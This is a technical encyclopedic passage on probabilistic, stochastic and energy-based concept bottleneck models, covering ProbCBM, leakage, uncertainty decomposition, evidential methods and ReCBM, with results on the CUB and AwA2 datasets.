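# Probabilistic, stochastic and energy-based concept bottleneck models

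## Concept bottleneck models and what one score per concept leaves out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier, usually a neural network, that works in two steps. It first predicts named concepts that a person can check, such as "yellow crown" or "hooked beak" in a photograph of a bird. It then predicts a label, such as the bird's species, using only those concepts, which form the bottleneck between the photograph and the label. A person can therefore see the concepts behind a prediction, correct any that are wrong and see how the prediction changes.

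A standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives each concept a single score and predicts the concepts separately. Since 2022, researchers have built versions that replace the scores with probability distributions, to represent how uncertain each concept prediction is and which concepts tend to occur together. Some are called probabilistic or stochastic CBMs. Others, called energy-based CBMs, assign every combination of values an energy, a number that is lower when the values fit together better.

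Classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the label existed by 2009 for faces and animals, but networks that predict the label directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the two-step approach by taking an ordinary network, resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and adding a training penalty that ties each neuron to its concept.

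### One photograph of a yellow warbler

Suppose x is a photograph of a yellow warbler, a small bird that is yellow nearly all over, with concepts c and species y. The concept predictor, g, turns x into one real number per concept, called a logit, and the sigmoid function turns each logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05. The label predictor, f, takes the concept scores and gives every species a probability, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, f is a single linear layer, so the score of a species is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

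Training requires photographs labelled with both concepts and species, and it uses two losses. The concept loss for one concept is the negative logarithm of the probability that g assigns to the correct value. If g assigns "yellow primary colour" a probability of 0.2 for the warbler, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The label loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct species.

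There are three ways to combine the two. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, each without the other. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once and minimises

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where a small λ favours getting the species right at the expense of the concepts. With λ at 0.01, the joint model of Koh and colleagues misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, against 24.0% for the independent one and 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. The price of the bottleneck was modest, in other words, and all three kinds of CBM got only about 3% of the individual concepts wrong.

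An intervention replaces a predicted concept at test time with a value from a person or another source. In an example from *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), a user notices that the model has "yellow primary colour" wrong for a yellow warbler and sets it to 1. The label predictor then runs again on the corrected concepts, and the probability of "yellow warbler" goes up. If f takes logits, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They also stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the bird. A concept can help predict the label without causing it.

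### Soft bottlenecks, hard bottlenecks and leakage

A soft bottleneck passes the concept probabilities or logits to the label predictor f, while a hard one passes only zeros and ones. When some concept predictions are uncertain, a hard model can sample many binary concept vectors from the predicted probabilities, run f on each and average the results. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) used 200 samples.

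*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model passes on a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's probability. An intervention replaces the mixture with the vector for the correct state.

Soft scores often give better label predictions than hard ones, and part of the gain can come from leakage, which is information in a concept's representation that goes beyond the concept's meaning and that the label predictor uses. Havasi and colleagues explain it with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts "fur" and "tail" cannot separate them. But joint training can produce a concept predictor that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat (0.97 and 0.96, say) and "tail" slightly above "fur" for a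 dog. This barely changes the concept loss, but it lets the label predictor classify the animal correctly by comparing the two scores.

This makes the explanation misleading, because anyone reading the list sees an animal with fur and a tail and can't tell that the second decimal place determined the label. It also makes interventions unreliable, because confirming "fur" by setting its score to 1 erases the code in the decimals and can make the predicted label less accurate.

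Concept scores can carry extra information even when the two networks are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd from even digits using only these two scores. The true concept labels would allow 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%. They attribute this to the fact that a concept's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so the scores carry a good deal of information about the shape of the data, whether or not this is intended.

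Hard bottlenecks remove the fine gradations, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless zero-or-one concepts can carry more information about the data than expected. Hard models also tend to predict labels less well. Havasi and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of concept completeness, meaning that the concept set omits some of the input's information about the label. The other cause they identify is that the concept predictor treats the concepts as independent.

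A soft score is meant to express doubt about a concept, but training can also use it to encode any other useful information, which interferes with that purpose. Replacing the score with a distribution does not remove this conflict, because a distribution has more parameters that training can use in the same way.

### Why the model is unsure

Even if there is no leakage and a score of 0.6 for "yellow belly" reflects real uncertainty about the concept, that uncertainty can have quite different causes.

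A bird's belly may be out of view in a photograph. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) designed their model for such cases, where photographs of the same species don't show the tail or belly, or the light changes the bird's apparent colour. They point out that random cropping, a routine way of adding variety to training images, produces more such images. Training on more photographs of other birds would not reveal the missing belly. Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove is called aleatoric uncertainty.

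The prediction may also be uncertain when the belly is clearly visible, because the training set contained few birds like this one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge and could be reduced with more of either. Kim and colleagues call the two kinds data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

Annotators are another source of uncertainty. Each concept label in the best-known bird dataset came from a single crowdworker without special knowledge of birds, and where one chose "red" for a belly, another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. This uncertainty is mostly aleatoric for the model, since more labels from similar people would reproduce the same split, but it may come from the annotator's ignorance, which an ornithologist would not share. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies annotators' uncertainty and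 allows for both kinds. The original bird annotators marked their answers "Guessing", "Probably" or "Definitely", but a concept label of 0 or 1 cannot record how sure they were. Collins and colleagues collected a new set of labels, CUB-S, in which people state probabilities.

The distinction between the two kinds is therefore less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on what is held fixed. A second photograph from the other side would settle the question about the belly, but it would be a different input, and by convention the input is held fixed.

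Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different remedies. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example of a restaurant review with the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might put the probability that the service was good at 60%. If it does so because its training data contained few hedges like "I suppose", the remedy is to collect more of them. If competent readers would disagree about the sentence, more data won't help, and the review should go to a person or the model should abstain.

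A single score cannot show whether a sentence is ambiguous or the training data did not determine the answer. Suppose five networks trained on the same reviews each estimate the probability that a concept is present in the sentence. If all five give 0.6, their agreement suggests that the sentence is ambiguous. If they give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is still 0.6, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Good calibration would not separate the two cases either, because it only means that concepts scored at 0.6 are present 60% of the time.

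### Which concepts go together

One score per concept also leaves out how the concepts depend on each other. The scores give each concept's marginal distribution, which is its probability taken alone, but not the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of concepts. A standard CBM in effect multiplies the marginals to get the joint distribution, which is correct only if the concepts are independent given the image.

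Havasi and colleagues mention "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. Suppose that a blurred photograph leaves the model undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Since the two cannot occur together and their probabilities add up to 1, exactly one of them must be present. Multiplication gives something else:

| Combination | True probability | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and scales | 0 | 0.25 |
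| Fur without scales | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scales without fur | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability goes to combinations that cannot occur, but both marginals are correct, so testing the concepts one at a time would not reveal the error. The problem is worst for a hard bottleneck, because half of the concept lists it draws describe impossible animals, and a label predictor trained on true concepts has never seen such lists. A soft bottleneck passes on the pair (0.5, 0.5) itself, and its label predictor can learn what that pair usually means.

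The gap also affects interventions. If a person confirms that the animal has fur, the probability of scales should fall from 0.5 to 0, but in a standard CBM it stays at 0.5. Propagation is the change that an intervention on one concept makes to the predictions of the others, and a standard CBM has none. Vandenhirtz and colleagues make the same criticism using the warbler. Once the user has said that the bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too. In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who corrects "yellow breast". This doesn't change the prediction for "yellow belly", so the user has to correct that and any other related concepts separately.

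In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues grouped related concepts by hand, so that the answer "the wing is red" sets all the wing colours together. This handles the simplest cases, colours that exclude each other on the same wing, but an answer about the crown's colour still does not change the predictions for the belly.

The independence assumption can cause larger errors when the model is less certain. If two concepts each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are present must lie between 0.98 and 0.99, however they are related, so multiplying them to get 0.9801 introduces little error. If each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Dependence between concepts therefore matters most for blurred, cropped or unfamiliar images, where users would also most like to know why the model is unsure.

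In measurements by Xu and colleagues, a standard CBM got 96.4% of the individual bird concepts right, but it got all 112 concepts right in only 36.4% of the photographs. If every concept in every photograph had the same, independent risk of error, that second figure would be below 2%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain photographs. Some photographs are presumably hard throughout, and when a bird resembles another species, the model will tend to wrongly assign it several of that species' concepts at once.

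### The datasets

Two of the three image collections that recur in this research are CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) and AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2). CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes as concepts, and most later work has done the same. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attributes.

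CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes and has no concept labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues took 143 concepts that earlier researchers had generated with the language model GPT-3, and labelled the pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. A concept counts as present if the picture matches its description better than it matches the negation. This avoids paying annotators, but concept accuracy then measures agreement with CLIP.

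In the usual version of CUB, all images of a species have the same concept labels, which matters for nearly every result obtained with the dataset. Koh and colleagues introduced this to clean up the noisy annotations. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. They acknowledge exceptions, since parts can be out of view, and males, females and young birds of one species can look different.

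In CUB, the species fixes the labels for all 112 concepts, which is awkward for a study of uncertainty. A warbler photographed from behind keeps the label "yellow belly", so a model that is certain about the hidden belly gets full marks, while one that expresses doubt is penalized. The labels also no longer show where annotators disagreed. Dependence between concepts is stronger than in nature, since at most 200 combinations of labels occur out of roughly 5 × 10³³ possible ones. Much of what a model learns on CUB about which concepts go together is therefore probably the table of which species has which attributes.

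### What the newer models turn into distributions

No model can store a separate probability for each of 5 × 10³³ combinations, and even a distribution over all of them would not express every kind of uncertainty. Each family of models therefore chooses a quantity inside the CBM and gives it a manageable distribution. Some models combine ideas from several families. For instance, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the Gaussian approach to a residual channel, made up of extra unnamed variables that let label-relevant information bypass the named concepts.

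| Family | Example | What becomes a distribution | Does a correction propagate to other concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic embeddings | ProbCBM, by Kim and colleagues | The vector that represents each concept | No |
| Bayesian, evidential and credal models | Probability intervals, by Mukherjee and colleagues | The network's weights, or the concept's probability itself, which becomes a range of values | Not in this example |
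| Autoregressive models | Hard CBM by Havasi and colleagues | The list of zeros and ones, predicted one concept at a time, each given the earlier ones | Yes |
| Gaussian logits | SCBM, by Vandenhirtz and colleagues | The logits of all concepts together, with a learned covariance | Yes |
| Energy functions | ECBM, by Xu and colleagues | Combinations of concepts and label, scored together with the input | Yes |

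## Ambiguous concepts as distributions over embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, and one can picture it as a point in space. Training places similar inputs close together. If a photograph shows a bird with its belly out of view, the network still computes a single point, which does not indicate that the belly was hidden. Kim and colleagues' model, ProbCBM, replaces the point for each concept with a probability distribution. Ideally, the distribution covers a small region if the concept is clearly visible and a large one if it is not.

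The method comes from research on image matching. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) used pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. If something covers most of the first digit and the second is clearly a 7, the picture may show 17 or 47. An ordinary embedding has to put the picture at one point, near the 17s, near the 47s or somewhere in between, while a hedged embedding spreads its probability over both places. The network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the probability that two pictures match is an average over points sampled from their distributions.

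In one test, Oh and colleagues identified the number in each picture from its five nearest neighbours among partly covered pictures. With two-dimensional embeddings, accuracy was 58.3% when pictures were embedded as points and 76.0% when they were embedded as distributions. With three dimensions, the gap was much smaller, at 87.4% against 90.9%.

The uncertainty in such an embedding concerns an input the network has already received. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) contrasts this with models whose distributions describe a part of the image the network has yet to predict. Hedged embeddings are therefore meant for aleatoric uncertainty, which is also ProbCBM's focus. In preliminary experiments by Oh and colleagues, their uncertainty score detected covered digits well but worked less well for numbers missing from the training set,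 where the uncertainty is epistemic.

### From the photograph to the species

ProbCBM passes the photograph through a shared network and then through a small separate module for each concept. For "yellow belly", the module outputs a mean vector m and a vector of variances v, with 16 numbers each. The embedding z then has a normal distribution:

z ~ N(m, diag(v))

Here diag(v) is a covariance matrix with the variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the 16 coordinates vary independently.

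Each concept also has two anchors in the same space, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". Training sets their positions, which are the same for all photographs. The model draws 50 samples of z and computes for each one

p(present | z) = sigmoid( a × ( ‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖ ) ),

where the double bars stand for ordinary distance and a is a positive number that training adjusts. If a is 5, its starting value, a sample that lies 0.4 from "present" and 1.0 from "absent" gets sigmoid(3), or about 0.95. The concept's probability is the average over the 50 samples.

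A single "present" anchor could also produce a probability, but training would then only push the embeddings of birds without the concept far away from it, in any direction. Kim and colleagues explain that the variances for these birds would become much larger than for birds with the concept, so a large variance would often just mean "absent". With the second anchor, training can pull these embeddings toward a specific point.

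To predict the species, the model joins the sampled vectors of all 112 concepts into one list of 1,792 numbers. A linear layer turns this list into a class embedding h with 128 numbers:

h = W [z₁, z₂, …, z₁₁₂] + b

Each species k has its own anchor gₖ, and the closest anchor gets the highest probability:

p(species k | h) = exp(−d‖h − gₖ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−d‖h − gⱼ‖),

where d is another positive number set by training. The model again averages over the 50 samples. The label predictor thus receives 16 numbers per concept instead of one probability, which leaves room for leakage, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

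### Training in two stages

The first stage trains only the concept predictor. Its loss is the usual concept loss plus a small multiple of a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the embedding of each concept with a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate:

KL = ½ Σᵢ ( vᵢ + mᵢ² − 1 − ln vᵢ )

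Without the KL term, the variances would tend to shrink to zero. If the belly is clearly yellow, any sample that moves towards "absent" increases the concept loss, so a smaller variance always lowers that loss. The KL term counteracts this because −ln vᵢ grows without limit as vᵢ approaches zero. Its weight is only 0.00005, since a strong pull towards the same distribution for every image would erase the differences between images.

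Oh and colleagues tested the effect of the KL term on their own model by measuring how closely the ranking of images by uncertainty agreed with the ranking by error, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For clean three-digit images and embeddings with three coordinates, the agreement was −0.08 without the term and 0.69 with it. For two-digit images and two coordinates, the term made little difference (0.75 and 0.80).

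The second stage trains the label predictor on the embeddings that the concept predictor produces. For each concept, with probability one half, it replaces the sampled embedding with the anchor for the true concept label. This keeps the label predictor from learning too much from wrong concepts. It also trains the label predictor on anchors, which it receives when a person corrects a concept.

### What the variance and the probability tell a user

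ProbCBM measures the uncertainty of a concept by the geometric mean of its 16 variances:

U = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₆)^(1/16)

The product of the variances is the determinant of diag(v), which indicates the volume of the region the distribution covers. Computing U requires no sampling.

The uncertainty then passes to the species through the linear layer. Entry j of the class embedding is a weighted sum of the 1,792 coordinates plus a constant. The coordinates are normal and independent, so the sum is normal too. The constant does not affect its spread, and the variances add up after multiplication by the squared weights:

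Var(hⱼ) = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ² vᵢ

If an entry of h gives a coordinate of "yellow belly" a weight of 2 and one of "yellow crown" a weight of 1, and both coordinates have the same variance, the "yellow belly" coordinate adds four times as much to the variance of that entry. Different entries of h depend on the same coordinates, so they are correlated. The full covariance matrix of h is WVWᵀ, where V is the diagonal matrix of all 1,792 variances. Kim and colleagues use its determinant as the uncertainty of the class prediction, so a user can trace uncertainty about the species back to particular concepts.

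The variance and the concept probability are different quantities, even though both seem to express doubt. Suppose the embedding had only one coordinate, with "absent" at −1, "present" at 1 and a equal to 5:

| Mean of the embedding | Variance | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the anchors (0) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Halfway between the anchors (0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| At "present" (1) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
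| At "present" (1) | 1 | 0.84 |

An embedding halfway between the anchors with a small variance gives the concept a probability of 0.5, with almost no uncertainty by ProbCBM's measure. This might happen when the belly is in full view but its colour is between yellow and white. If the embedding is near "present" with a large variance, the model rates "yellow" as more likely than not, perhaps because the rest of the bird looks like a warbler, but the photograph does not determine the embedding well.

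The probability is therefore more useful for judging whether the belly is yellow, and the variance for deciding whether to look for a better photograph. Neither is enough on its own for choosing which concepts to check by hand. For example, ranking them by variance alone would put the borderline belly last.

Training should make borderline cases with a small variance fairly rare. If half of the images that look a certain way have the concept, the best probability is 0.5, and any distribution centred on the midpoint gives that, whether narrow or wide. The concept loss is therefore the same for both, but the KL term is lower for the wide one. In an example from Kim and colleagues for the concept "buff leg colour", the embedding of a bird with buff legs lies near the "present" anchor and that of a bird with red legs lies near the "absent" anchor. The embeddings of two birds whose legs are out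 of view lie between the anchors and have large variances.

When all images of a species share the same concept labels, the variance can also indicate that a feature is hidden, which the probability cannot. If a warbler's yellow belly is out of view, training still pushes the probability of "yellow" toward 1, but the variance can be large. The AwA2 labels mark deer as having horns and spots, and for a picture of a deer with neither visible, the model's predictions for both had high uncertainty.

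In 16 dimensions, the probability and U can diverge further. The probability depends mostly on where the samples lie along the line between the anchors, whereas U weights all 16 coordinates equally, and doubling one variance raises it by only about 4%. Much of a large U can therefore come from directions that hardly affect the prediction. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a bird for which ProbCBM gave "white underparts" a probability of 1.00 and an uncertainty of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also notes that the distribution describes a hidden vector between the image and the concepts, not the concepts themselves.

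### Accuracy with and without the distributions

Kim and colleagues compared ProbCBM with a standard CBM and the concept embedding model (CEM) on CUB at two image sizes. All the models used ResNet18, a fairly small image network, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Image width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 224 | 95.0% | 67.0% |
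| ProbCBM without distributions | 224 | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| ProbCBM | 224 | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| CBM | 299 | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| ProbCBM | 299 | 95.6% | 71.8% |
| CEM | 299 | 95.4% | 75.9% |

The version without distributions keeps the vectors and anchors but represents each concept as a single point. Its accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of the full model's, less than the variation between training runs. On AwA2, where Kim and colleagues kept only the 45 attributes that a photograph can show, both versions reached 88.0%, against 87.7% for the CBM. The distributions add uncertainty estimates but hardly any accuracy. They aren't needed for prediction either, since using the means instead of 50 samples gave 67.9% on the smaller CUB images.

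CEM's lead of about four points comes mainly from joint training and has little to do with distributions. Because CEM trains its concept and label predictors together, its vectors can encode whatever helps to identify the species, whereas ProbCBM trains its concept embeddings before its label predictor.

When Penaloza and colleagues retrained the models in their own setup, ProbCBM kept the small advantage over a standard CBM on CUB that it had shown in 2023. It scored 74.2% against the CBM's 73.0% with sequential training and 76.6% against 75.3% with joint training, while a jointly trained CEM reached 80.0%. On AwA2, ProbCBM did worse than the standard CBM under both schemes, by four points with joint training. It also had about 90 million parameters, against 21 million for the CBM, and took roughly twice as long to train.

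Kim and colleagues suggested that modelling uncertainty would make the model less dependent on correct concept labels, but Penaloza and colleagues' results count against this. They randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the concept labels before training and found ProbCBM extremely sensitive to the errors, with some scores falling by half. A network can learn to assign a large variance to a hidden belly because the photograph shows that it is hidden, but nothing in the photograph indicates that a label was flipped at random.

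### Hiding part of the picture

If the variances reflect what is visible, they should grow when part of the image is hidden. Kim and colleagues first tested this on synthetic images of up to four handwritten digits, where each digit is a concept and the combination determines the class. Covering the top half of a digit raised the uncertainty of that concept and of the class. An image with neither a 0 nor a 1 also got a high uncertainty for "1", which is harder to justify because the absence of a 1 is plain to see.

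The main test on CUB measured how often a model's uncertainty rose when the centre of an image was covered by a square of 64 by 64 pixels, a little under 5% of a 299 by 299 image. The test compared ProbCBM with a CBM, CEM and a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages over 50 such runs. ProbCBM's uncertainty rose in a larger share of images than any other model's, for both concepts and classes. Adding dropout to the plain CBM increased its share.

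The comparison is not quite even because Kim and colleagues measured ProbCBM's uncertainty by its variances and the other models' uncertainty by entropy. Entropy is a function of the predicted probability that is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it can fall when information disappears. If the patch covers some yellow feathers and the probability of "yellow belly" drops from 0.6 to 0.2, entropy falls although the picture shows less of the bird. ProbCBM also has concept probabilities, so scoring it by entropy too would have shown how much of its lead came from the model and how much from the measure.

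The count also ignores the size of each rise, and a score that moved at random would rise in about half of the images. Other results from Kim and colleagues partly address this. Uncertainty rose more when they covered larger patches or shifted the colours further. When they sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower concept and class accuracy. This supports using the variance as a warning sign, though Penaloza and colleagues later found that it hardly changed when they blocked random parts of the photographs.

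ProbCBM detected fewer of the increases when each concept's vector had four coordinates instead of 16. Beyond a certain length, adding more coordinates made no difference.

### Why the concepts remain independent

ProbCBM has a covariance matrix for each concept, but none of these matrices relates one concept to another. The matrix for "fur" describes how the 16 coordinates of the fur embedding vary. Filling in its zeros would let those coordinates vary together, but it would still contain nothing about "scales". The model draws the two embeddings separately, so for a given photograph

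p(fur and scales | x) = p(fur | x) × p(scales | x),

just as in a standard CBM, with the same impossible combinations as a result.

Predictions for different concepts can still be correlated across photographs, because all the modules use the same image features. A user corrects a concept by replacing its samples with the right anchor. This reduces the concept's variance to zero and lowers the uncertainty about the class, but it does not change the other 111 concept embeddings. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore expected interventions on ProbCBM to work about as well as on CEM.

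Capturing the dependence between concepts would take a covariance matrix. A matrix covering all 1,792 coordinates has about 1.6 million distinct entries, which the model would have to predict for every photograph. With one logit per concept, there are only 6,328. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic model therefore replaces the vectors with single logits so that it can model how concepts relate to each other.

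### What later work kept

Several later models use parts of ProbCBM. *EQ-CBM* (Sangwon Kim and colleagues, 2024) combines a probabilistic treatment of concepts with energy functions and quantised vectors, which come from a limited set. The energy-based model of Xu and colleagues learns a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, much like ProbCBM's two anchors, but it scores combinations of concepts instead of measuring distances.

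Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the input. This raised ProbCBM's class accuracy on CUB from 71.8% to 74.1%, a larger gain than the distributions had brought. The KL term already limits this information, but with a very small weight. They avoided anchors in their own design because anchors slow prediction and add settings to tune.

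Outside concept bottleneck models, researchers still use much the same method. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which matches chest X-rays with written reports, represents each image and each report by a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance. It also uses a KL term to keep the variances from degenerating. Its formula for comparing two distributions includes both variances, so a vague report and a clear one with the same mean get different scores. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) points out that ProbCBM's uncertainty, by contrast, belongs to a bottleneck trained for one task, and a new set of concepts requires new labels and new training.

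## Bayesian, evidential and credal treatments of concepts

ProbCBM's distributions all come from a single trained network, so they do not show whether a second network trained on the same photographs would have predicted something else. Bayesian methods address this by treating the network's weights as unknown. They start from a prior, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before training, and update it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. The probability of a concept is then an average over the posterior:

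p(present | x, data) = ∫ p(present | x, w) p(w | data) dw,

where w stands for all the weights of the network.

Evidential and credal models work on the concept's probability instead, and a method called BC-LLM puts a distribution over the choice of concepts.

### Averaging over several networks

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it with a few samples. Monte Carlo dropout, which Kim and colleagues compared with ProbCBM, produces these samples by running the network repeatedly with different random parts switched off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an efficient form of variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution close to it. In an ensemble, several networks trained from different random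 starting points serve as rough samples from the posterior.

Either way, the result is several probabilities p₁, …, p_M for the same concept, with an average p̄. Their total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The maximum, at a probability of 0.5, is 0.69. The total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + [ H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ) ]

The average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains within each network. The part in square brackets is epistemic, and it is zero if all the networks agree and grows as they disagree more.

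| Probabilities from five networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The first two rows show the five networks from the restaurant review example. The last row is a real case from *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), where five CBMs trained on CUB gave different predictions for whether a bird had grey legs. The bird was a groove-billed ani, which the model misclassified as a shiny cowbird, another dark bird. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set "grey legs" to the average of the five networks' predictions and changed nothing else. This lowered the epistemic uncertainty about the species by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept.

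Across the test set, epistemic uncertainty about the concepts correlated strongly with epistemic uncertainty about the species (a rank correlation of 0.93). Uncertainty about the species correlated less strongly with mistakes (0.46). Averaging the five networks raised accuracy from 70.7% for a single network to 77.6%.

The epistemic part measures disagreement, which is not quite the same as ignorance, because networks with the same architecture and training data can agree on a wrong answer. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) examined ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks and found that their epistemic uncertainty does not always behave as it should. It proposes training ensembles with an added "conflictual" loss, which restored the expected behaviour without reducing the ensembles' accuracy or calibration.

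### A distribution over the concept's probability

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation per prediction as a single model, whereas an evidential network needs only one pass. For each concept, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the concept's probability. The mean of this distribution is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β represents the amount of evidence.

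| | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(200, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Range containing the middle 95% | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Uncertainty u = 2/(α + β) | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Suppose that every probability of "yellow belly" is equally plausible at first. Seeing one similar bird with a yellow belly and one without gives a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which leaves the probability very uncertain, and more photographs would reduce that uncertainty. Seeing 199 of each gives Beta(200, 200), which is concentrated near one half, so the remaining doubt about whether a particular bird has a yellow belly is aleatoric.

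The uncertainty u comes from subjective logic, which Gao and colleagues describe as an extension of probability that allows for "I don't know". Subjective logic divides a total of 1 among belief that the concept is present, belief that it is absent, and uncertainty. For Beta(2, 2), the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

### Why the evidence may not reflect what the model knows

The comparison with counting birds is limited because the network learns to output whatever α and β make the training loss small, rather than counting anything. The usual losses do not favour the right amount of evidence.

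The ordinary concept loss, applied to the mean probability, is 0.69 for both Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200). Another loss, which averages the negative logarithm over the whole distribution, is 0.83 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.69 for Beta(200, 200), whether or not the belly is yellow. A network can therefore reduce this second loss by increasing α and β together, even if it has seen only four photographs.

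*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) generalises this result. It requires a loss to reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty and to make that uncertainty vanish as the amount of data tends to infinity. It proves that averaging a standard loss, such as the log loss or the squared error of the probabilities, does not meet these requirements, and that the networks essentially never report their epistemic uncertainty properly. Bayesian variants of the losses also fail. They add a regularising term that typically pulls the distribution towards Beta(1, 1), where all probabilities are equally plausible. This stops the evidence from growing without limit, but the amount of evidence then depends partly on how heavily the designer weights the term.

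Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these measures are relative, not absolute. A higher u may still indicate that the model knows less about one image than about another, but a value of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. The networks did not rank inputs especially well either when Mukherjee and colleagues compared methods on four text datasets. On all four, evidential uncertainty was less closely related to prediction errors than the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles.

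### ReCBM and the repair of doubtful concepts

*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gives each concept a Beta distribution and uses its uncertainty to decide which concepts the model should correct. It partly answers the objection with an extra loss that compares the uncertainty u with the network's mistakes during training, pushing u towards 1 where the predicted concept is wrong and towards 0 where it is right.

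This trains the network to output a useful u, but it makes u a warning of possible errors rather than a measure of missing knowledge. A concept prediction can be wrong because the image is ambiguous or because the network was trained on too few similar images, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. The loss also gives the rare errors as much total weight as the many correct predictions. On its own, it therefore favours a u of 0.5 for a concept with an average risk of error, even if that risk is only 5%.

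ReCBM then revises the concepts using three tables of pairwise relations. Co-occurrence links concepts that tend to be in the same state, implication links a concept to others that its presence supports, and exclusion links concepts that rarely appear together. Sui and colleagues initialise the tables from the training labels by checking which combinations are rarer than they would be if the concepts were independent. Training then adjusts the tables. On CUB, the strongest links include "yellow belly" with "yellow primary colour" (0.97) and the exclusion of "small" and "medium" size (0.99).

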